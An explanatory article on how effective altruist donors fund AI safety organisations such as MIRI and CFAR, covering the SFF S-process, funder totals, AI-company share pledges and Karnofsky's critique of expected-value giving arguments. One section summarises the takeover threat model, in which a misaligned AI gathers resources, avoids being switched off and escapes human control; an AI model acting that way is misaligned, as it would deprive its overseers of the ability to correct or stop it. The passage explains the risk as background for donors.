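# Effective altruist funding of AI safety organisations: how recipients are chosen and how much donors are advised to give

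## Effective altruism, MIRI and CFAR: what a donor needs to know

Effective altruism is a movement, and a set of ideas, about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and time. Seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name in December 2011, according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). People in the movement give to malaria programmes and campaigns against factory farming. Since about 2010, some have also given to organisations working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on AI safety directly. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of MIRI's circle, teaches reasoning techniques. Until 2020, most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, many of whom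 hoped its workshops would bring recruits into AI safety.

Anyone thinking of supporting either one has to decide which organisation should get the money, and how much of their income to give.

### Two separate questions

The philosopher William MacAskill notes that people can do more good either by setting aside more resources for it or by using those resources more effectively. His definition of effective altruism covers only the second. It describes a research project on how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project that acts on the findings. As a working assumption, "good" means people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. People can take part whether they give one per cent of their salary or half.

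MacAskill deliberately left any duty to sacrifice out of his definition of effective altruism. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no such duty in the definition and 12.5 per cent wanted one. Ordinary members were divided. In a 2017 survey open to anyone, 56.5 per cent of the 1,843 respondents regarded effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. A definition without a duty to sacrifice could also appeal to people with very different moral views and incomes.

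Arithmetic also favours starting with the choice of recipient. The good a donor does is roughly the amount given multiplied by the good each dollar does. Someone who earns $100,000 and gives $1,000 could give ten times as much with some effort, but giving a hundred times as much would take the whole salary. The good each dollar does may have much more room to grow. LessWrong's *Effective Altruism*, an entry on a discussion site popular with people in the movement, presents this as the basic idea, saying that giving a hundred times more is very hard, while a little research into recipients might have an effect of about that size. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, says some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

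Those ratios are most believable where someone can count the results, as with bednets and children's deaths. Nobody has a comparable count for work against AI catastrophe, so a donor may believe that recipients differ enormously and still not know which is better. How much to give is a separate question, which depends on the donor's income and dependants and on what people owe to strangers. The choice of recipient still affects the answer, because the better the recipient, the more good a donor forgoes with each dollar kept.

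### Choosing a problem before choosing a recipient

Effective altruists usually pick a problem first and then look for organisations that work on it. They ask how large the problem is (its importance), how much an effort to solve it would achieve (its tractability) and how few resources it already attracts (its neglectedness). These look like three items on a checklist, but *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, explains that they are factors in an equation, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised:

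$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The first fraction on the right is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

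Pandemic prevention shows how importance, neglectedness and tractability are assessed. *Effective altruism in depth* puts US spending on it at about $8 billion a year, against about $280 billion on counterterrorism. An extra $80 million would therefore raise pandemic spending by one per cent and counterterrorism spending by about 0.03 per cent, a thirty-five-fold difference in neglectedness. Pandemics also rank higher on importance when measured by deaths, since terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 more than 21 million in under five. Tractability is harder to quantify. According to the Thing of Things essay, few people try to solve the equation because they can seldom put exact figures on it. The factors can also conflict, since a problem may attract little money because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

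AI catastrophe scores very high on importance if the danger is real. It also scores high on neglectedness. According to the same introduction, only a few thousand researchers are working to keep AI systems in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions are working to make them more powerful. It is far less clear whether more money would make AI much safer. A high score for the problem also doesn't mean that a particular organisation working on it will make progress.

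The same reasoning about extra units also supports earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the salary. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a critical review of MacAskill in the London Review of Books, illustrates the argument with doctors. The average doctor in a rich country helps to save many lives, but one more doctor there saves few, because others already do most of the life-saving work. On this view, a talented student might do more good in finance than in medicine, provided the donations fund work that would otherwise not happen. MacAskill lists finance, "in order to do good through donating", among the careers people have chosen because of effective altruist ideas.

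### Why some people expect a catastrophe from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. MacAskill's short introduction *Effective Altruism* gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The case for adding AI is roughly as follows.

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that equal or surpass people at every task. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell from those numbers what aims it will pursue. MIRI's slogan for this is that AIs are "grown, not crafted". If a very capable system ended up with aims that differed from what people wanted, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any aim. If it also planned and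 invented better than people do, they might never regain control. *Effective altruism in depth* compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose future now depends on what humans do. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of giving AI systems the right aims.

People who accept each step can still disagree widely about how likely the bad ending is. The introduction treats loss of control as the worst of several possibilities, which also include general abundance and extreme power in the hands of a few. MIRI (2025) is much more certain. It quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI says some journalists hailed the book and others dismissed it. Much of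 the dispute is about whether developers will learn to control AI systems' aims before the systems become too capable to correct. Timing also matters. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away, and one of them estimated 52 years.

### MIRI since 2000

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which it then called "Friendly AI".

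MIRI says it mostly built communities from about 2006 to 2012, including the rationality community, a loose network of people who study how to think more clearly. The institute sold its old name and its conference, the Singularity Summit, at the end of 2012 and became MIRI in January 2013. That year it made technical research its main activity, with a programme called Agent Foundations, which uses mathematics to study how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. It started a second programme, which involved much more engineering, in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the second programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

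MIRI then spent two years looking for other plans. In 2023, ChatGPT and its successors made AI a public subject, and politicians and the press took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. By then MIRI had also become even less hopeful about a technical solution. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

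Today MIRI's communications team of about seven tries to alert the public, while its governance team works out what a halt would require. The governance work includes a draft agreement and ways to monitor computer chips. MIRI also still does a little alignment research. Its output in 2026 has included a news channel called AI StopWatch and memos for policymakers, one of them about an OpenAI model that autonomously disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its usual spending in recent years.

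### CFAR since 2012

CFAR came out of MIRI, where Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address this. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the legal entity to July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation; it took its present name a year later. The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* dates the founding to 2012 and lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders.

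CFAR's main product was a four-and-a-half-day residential workshop, which cost $3,900. The classes taught small, practical techniques. A trigger-action plan ties an intended action to a cue, such as taking the stairs whenever you see them. In a "double crux", two people who disagree look for a point on which both would change their minds. CFAR also ran summer camps for high-school students and, with MIRI, workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. At the end of 2016, Salamon announced that the organisation would focus on AI safety.

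CFAR (2025) counts about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. The pandemic then stopped them, and Salamon was also having doubts about what she had been doing. CFAR calls the next five years "hibernation", although it announced four free workshops in a village near Prague in 2022. Regular workshops resumed in California in November 2025 and continued in Texas in January 2026, and CFAR (2026) advertised another for that autumn in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR now asks people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality because it no longer wants to look like the one official organisation for the subject.

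CFAR's purpose has changed more than its timetable. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Salamon writes that CFAR is no longer trying to recruit people into AI safety or to improve AI policy. Instructors work part-time, and workshop guests are supposed to judge for themselves whether the techniques help them. MIRI's work has also changed, with gifts paying largely for mathematics in 2015 and largely for books, interviews and treaty drafts in 2025. A donor reading an old assessment of either organisation should therefore check when it was written.

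### Funders and legal forms

A handful of names recur whenever effective altruists discuss money for this work:

- GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and publishes recommendations that more than 150,000 donors have used.
- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants mainly with the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
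- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of several recommenders whose judgements an algorithm combines.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, one of a family called Effective Altruism Funds, pools donations and lets its own grantmakers pick the recipients.
- Individual donors range from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to people who give small sums; MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the number who have ever given to the institute at 4,872, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that about 350 took part in its latest appeal.

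The recipient's legal form also affects what a gift costs the donor and what it can pay for. Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit from their taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby freely in pursuit of its mission, but gifts to it are not deductible. MIRI and CFAR are both 501(c)(3)s. MIRI says this status somewhat limits its policy work, and that it works closely with groups whose different legal structures leave them freer to engage in advocacy.

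For a donor who itemises deductions and has a marginal tax rate of 35 per cent, a $1,000 gift to MIRI costs $650 after tax. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, so for the same cost the donor could give it only $650, and it would have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to match the gift to MIRI.

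## How money reaches AI safety organisations

Most AI safety funding comes from a few very rich people, and gifts of $1,000 make up a small part of it. The rich donors seldom pick every recipient themselves. Some employ staff to choose for them, while others rely on outside advisers or on funds that other people run.

### A foundation with programme staff

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Its staff find most recipients through their own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field by Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects. One staff member investigates each possible grant. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

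Coefficient shortened its procedure because its leaders think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

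An applicant's prospects therefore depend heavily on what one or two people think of the work, and few other funders could replace a grant of that size. Coefficient Giving also says that a shortage of staff time is its main constraint and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals, so a refusal is fairly weak evidence that a project is bad.

### SFF's S-process

Tallinn's fund, SFF, relies on a changing group of part-time recommenders. Of the twelve who took part in 2025, six worked on a general Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. All twelve could evaluate any eligible application.

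The "S" in S-process stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies. To be sure of a place in the round it must win a Speculation Grant, a faster award that one of about 40 trusted "speculators" can approve. Over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one, SFF says.
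2. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how the value of further dollars falls as the applicant receives more. SFF calls the resulting curve a marginal utility function. The recommenders discuss their views and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate successive dollars.
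4. An algorithm hands out the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
5. The funder looks at the result and may change the amounts.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and two recommenders, Ann and Ben. A theory lab, a policy group and a summer school apply. For each applicant, Ann and Ben score the value of the first dollar from 0 to 10 and say how much money the applicant could receive before another dollar would be worth nothing. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line between those two points.

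| Applicant | Ann: value of first dollar | Ann: value reaches zero at | Ben: value of first dollar | Ben: value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory lab | 10 | $500,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Policy group | 6 | $300,000 | 3 | $300,000 |
| Summer school | 0 | $0 | 10 | $400,000 |

The funder trusts Ann a little more than Ben. He values the first dollar through Ann at 10, falling to zero at $1 million, and the first dollar through Ben at 8, falling to zero at $800,000. The algorithm keeps giving money to whichever recommender has the higher value, so it stops when the two values are equal and the budget has run out. If Ann gets $a$ dollars and Ben gets $b$:

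$$10-\frac{a}{100{,}000}=8-\frac{b}{100{,}000}, \qquad a+b=600{,}000$$

Ann therefore gets $400,000 to allocate and Ben gets $200,000.

Ann's first $200,000 goes to the theory lab. By then she values the lab's next dollar at 6, the same as the policy group's first, so her other $200,000 is split equally between the two. The lab ends with $300,000 and the policy group with $100,000. Ben's whole $200,000 goes to the summer school, because even after the school has received it all, he values its next dollar at 5, more than the first dollar to any other organisation.

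The summer school gets a third of the budget although Ann thinks it deserves nothing. SFF designed the process this way to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Ann can't get more money for her favourites by doubling all her scores, because the funder's curves fix the amount she controls and only the ratios between her scores affect how she divides it.

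For the 2025 round, SFF also built a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. Human recommenders could publicly disown a grant they disliked, but the grant could still go ahead. SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, even though at least two recommenders disowned the grant.

SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom Track recommenders and $46,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the simulated average contributed nothing. Two of MIRI's leaders, Soares and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among the six Main Track recommenders, but that track supplied only about three per cent of the total. A committee that needed a majority for each grant might have given MIRI much less.

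The curves also show where more money would have gone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the algorithm with larger budgets for *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). If the budget had been $15 million larger, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $1.21 million more and MIRI only $160,000 more. Beyond the grants they had already recommended, the recommenders apparently saw much less use for money at MIRI than at METR.

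### Why Tallinn handed over the decision

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender three times, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn created the fund largely so that others would decide where his donations went. Tallinn could then credibly tell people that the choice wasn't his, and no longer had to worry that anyone he talked to was really trying to raise money. Mowshowitz considers this "a huge deal", because fundraising can damage both a rich person's friendships and the quality of the information he gets.

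Tallinn still decides how far to trust each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not endorse. SFF can also reverse a recommendation. According to Manifund, SFF withdrew one for the alignment researcher John Wentworth in October 2026 over public statements it found objectionable, and the funders declined to pay the rest of the money.

The curves can also look more precise than the judgements behind them. Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours on the 2024 and 2025 rounds but couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The algorithm makes those judgements consistent, but it can't correct a recommender's misunderstanding of an organisation.

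### Pooled funds, regrantors and direct gifts

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the obvious pooled fund for smaller donors, and it made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024. It made only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and Effective Altruism Funds closed it in August 2026. The departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time head and about $1 million to start with.

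Most of the old fund's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a system that began in July 2026 and closely resembles the S-process. It has fifteen part-time evaluators, including Soares, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, and aims to run a round every month, whereas an S-process round takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons charges five per cent on top of each grant and looks for donors with some real chance of distributing at least $50,000 in a round.

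Regranting puts even more weight on individual judgement. A donor gives a budget to one person, a regrantor, who picks recipients independently. Manifund runs such a scheme alongside a public list of projects that anyone can fund directly, and it can pay out within days. Between January and the start of November 2026, Manifund moved about $7 million to roughly 167 projects. A regrantor who knows a field well may spot good work before a foundation hears of it, but nobody has to check the regrantor's choice before the money goes out.

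Donors can also give directly to an organisation. Mowshowitz thinks this makes most sense when the donor knows something that large funders don't, such as how good an obscure researcher's work is. Very rich donors can also hire advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving plans for people who donate at least $1 million a year.

### Who supplies the money

Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Adding Manifund's figures for the other funders brings the total to about $510 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

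| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 5% |
| SFF | $34m | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | 5% |

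These totals are rough. They count some dollars twice, because funders give to one another, and not all of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the EA Forum, puts AI's share of SFF's 2025 money at about 86 per cent. The 2026 column also combines grants already made with targets and unconfirmed grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and by 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. If those two funders give less than expected, Coefficient's share will be higher than 54 per cent.

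Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune reaches the field by several routes. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Moskovitz joined Tallinn in SFF's main 2026 round and is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. SFF's recommenders and Lightcone's evaluators don't work for Coefficient, so an organisation that Coefficient rejects can still get some of Moskovitz's money if they judge it more favourably.

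Effective altruists lost a major funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed the FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme that had started in February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The scandal damaged the movement's reputation as well as its budget.

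The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave more after FTX collapsed. The rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023, excluding $9.6 million that a separate programme organised. SFF doesn't say whether FTX was the reason, and the increase was far smaller than the sum Bankman-Fried's fund had planned to give. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of one animal welfare charity said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Partly to reduce that reliance, SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, which promise some recipients money only if they also raise it from other people. Coefficient's share of the total suggests the field still relies heavily on one funder.

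### New money from AI companies

The next large donors may be people who work at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. In its filing, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled on recipients or dates.

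Gifts from other staff look more certain. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. One estimate put the combined value of the employees' pledges, the company's matching shares and the fund at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, which reduced that value to about $144 billion.

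Little of this can reach charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Donors can leave shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no deadline for paying money out. They don't have to support AI safety either, and Pollard describes charities in global health and animal welfare preparing for the same windfall. Still, one per cent of $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, about three-quarters of what the AI safety field expects to receive in 2026.

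OpenAI's contribution is harder to judge. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company and plans to spend on AI safety as well as on medical research and civil society. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI's employees, like Anthropic's, to have much more money to give as they became able to sell their shares, but he gave no figure for how much would go to AI safety.

This money creates a conflict of interest. AI safety organisations test AI companies' products, investigate their accidents and sometimes lobby to restrict them. The international halt that MIRI wants would presumably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares, so a donor who still holds them would lose money if MIRI succeeded. An organisation hoping for such donors may soften its criticism without anybody asking it to.

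Existing funders have a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient's grants and helped to investigate a hack by OpenAI's agents. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, though, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price.

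Some funders have adopted stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. This protects its independence but excludes what may become the field's largest source of donations.

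Donors could all run short of money at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter reported an estimate from Claude that the chance of such a fall was 10 per cent, and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would be worth much less then, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. But an organisation that had just doubled its staff would still have to pay them.

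### What MIRI and CFAR received

MIRI's latest appeal combined these channels. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, $582,427 of it on the last day of the year. Most were new to MIRI, but the 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money. SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds, which brought the total to $3.4 million, a little over half the goal.

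In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to close the gap, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave it $10 million. MIRI says its reserves have roughly tripled as a result. Altogether it raised about $16.3 million, enough to cover more than two years' spending at its 2025 rate. Moskovitz supplied 61 per cent of that sum, and the 350 donors in the December appeal supplied 11 per cent.

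In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from SFF and $166,000 from one private donor, which together is about a fiftieth of what MIRI raised between December 2025 and early 2026. CFAR also received gifts from its year-end appeal, which it says fell short of its goal but helped to pay the staff who were preparing new workshops. It earns some income that doesn't depend on donors by charging for its workshops and renting out its venue in Bodega Bay, California.

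## The argument from high stakes and GiveWell's 2012 refusal to recommend MIRI

Supporters of MIRI have long argued that a gift to it may do far more good than a gift to an excellent health charity, because so much depends on whether humanity survives. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, examined this argument several times between 2010 and 2012, and each time declined to recommend the institute, then called the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of it.

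### From future lives to a gift today

The argument has four premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be $10^{16}$ of them, more than a million for everyone alive today.
2. Their lives matter as much as the lives of people alive now.
3. A gift to an AI safety organisation slightly lowers the chance that humanity dies out.
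4. Donors should choose the gift with the highest expected value, which they find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

If there could be $N$ future people, a gift that lowers the chance of extinction by $\Delta p$ saves $N \times \Delta p$ lives in expectation. Suppose that $N$ is $10^{16}$ and that \$1,000 given to a health charity saves one life. The same sum given to AI safety would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in $10^{16}$. If it lowered the chance by one in a trillion, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

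In the weak version of the argument, the donor has no real idea what $\Delta p$ is, but reasons that it can't be zero and that with stakes this high any other figure justifies giving. Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky something like this. This reasoning is flawed because nothing anyone learned about the organisation's staff or plans could change its conclusion. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody understands the risks well enough to tell a minute probability from one with dozens more zeros after the decimal point. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that such reasoning was very shaky, but replied that people worried about AI seldom use it and don't need it.

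The strong version of the argument relies on a sizeable probability. Yudkowsky thinks smarter-than-human AI is very likely to have an extremely large effect, and that people can do something about it. Some supporters add that the argument holds even if future generations count for nothing. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who discussed the question with Karnofsky in 2010, calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million people who are already alive.

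Even on the strong version of the argument, a single donor barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. If a research programme costs $100 million and has a one per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all eight billion people, a $1,000 gift pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme. That amounts to a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, or 800 expected lives saved. Beckstead pointed out that a voter in an American swing state has roughly the same chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people think such voters are being fooled. However, the calculation is only as reliable as the one per cent estimate, which somebody has to justify.

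### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and both he and Karnofsky think paying would be a mistake.

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. When Beckstead compared such gifts to voting, Karnofsky answered that low odds alone didn't bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability, except that it seemed very low.

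Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum for a probability they can't estimate. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in thirty years, but he was confident the odds were at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he couldn't set any minimum for the institute's chance of success. He also thought ordinary good works might help humanity survive by adding to the world's resources and skills. An AI safety organisation therefore had to improve humanity's chances by more than ordinary good works did.

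### How far to trust a rough estimate

Karnofsky made a more general case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would cut the first restaurant's score to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

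A donor can treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. The donor starts with a prior, a view of how much good such gifts usually do, and combines it with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the estimate is $x$ with an error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the adjusted value is:

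$$\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Take a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate that a particular gift is worth 1,000:

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Calculation | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (1 + 0.001) / (1 + 0.000001) | 1.001 |
| 10 | (1 + 10) / (1 + 0.01) | 10.9 |
| 1 | (1 + 1,000) / (1 + 1) | 500.5 |

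Donors should therefore give little weight to a wild guess that a gift is a thousand times as good as usual. For the mugger, Karnofsky uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of $X$ whose error has a standard deviation of $X$. The adjusted value is then $X/(X^2+1)$, which falls as the claim grows, from about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000 to about 0.000001 for a claim of a million. Donors who instead assume that the claim has a 99.99 per cent chance of being wrong may feel very cautious, but they would value the two claims at 0.1 and 100.

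Karnofsky didn't want donors to apply the formula mechanically, because they seldom know how wide either distribution is. He used it to defend some rules of thumb, such as demanding more evidence for larger gifts and trusting a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of evidence support it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and now runs Anthropic, added that maximising expected value may be the right goal in theory but a poor way to make decisions, because people so easily get explicit calculations wrong. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* soon provided an example, reporting that its staff had found major problems in one of the best-known sources of estimates for foreign aid.

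### The dispute over the prior

Several critics accepted that donors should adjust rough estimates, but doubted Karnofsky's prior. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more, objected that the normal distribution's tails are too thin for cases like the mugger's. Under the prior in the table, a gift worth 11 is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely than a gift worth 1, and a gift worth 1,000 is practically impossible. That prior contradicts effective altruists' usual claims about how much charities differ.

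A prior with a fatter tail gives a different answer. Suppose one organisation in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, so the average is about 2. An evaluator correctly identifies 90 per cent of the outstanding organisations but also mistakes 10 per cent of the ordinary ones for outstanding. An organisation the evaluator calls outstanding has only a 0.9 per cent chance of being so, yet its expected value is about 9.9. The donor should cut the estimate from 1,000 to about 10, but the organisation may still be the best one available to fund.

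Yudkowsky made a different objection when GiveWell's post appeared on LessWrong. Karnofsky's charts paired priors with estimates so far away that the two could hardly both be right. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who saw such a result should conclude that something was wrong, instead of averaging the two. The 10.9 in the table has this problem. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 10, a result of 1,000 is about 99 standard deviations from what the prior predicts, so the donor should question the prior or the stated error before accepting 10.9. The objection doesn't apply to the 1.001, because an estimate that rough could easily come out at 1,000 by chance.

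How widely charities differ also matters. David Barry, another commenter, started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saved a life for $100, and assumed this figure came from the best five per cent of such charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Nobody had good data on which range was closer to the truth.

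Karnofsky's calculation is therefore a good reason to reject the weak version of the argument from high stakes, in which the estimate is based on almost no evidence. It is a much less effective reply to a donor who has real evidence for a one per cent chance of success. To answer that donor, Karnofsky had to examine what the institute was doing.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more money. He accepted that AI could end humanity, but he saw few achievements that showed the institute had the right team. He suggested that its researchers prove themselves in a harmless field such as speech recognition or translation. They feared that publishing useful advances might help someone else build dangerous AI first. They agreed with him about Pascal's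 mugging and said the institute didn't use such arguments, though others might use them on its behalf.

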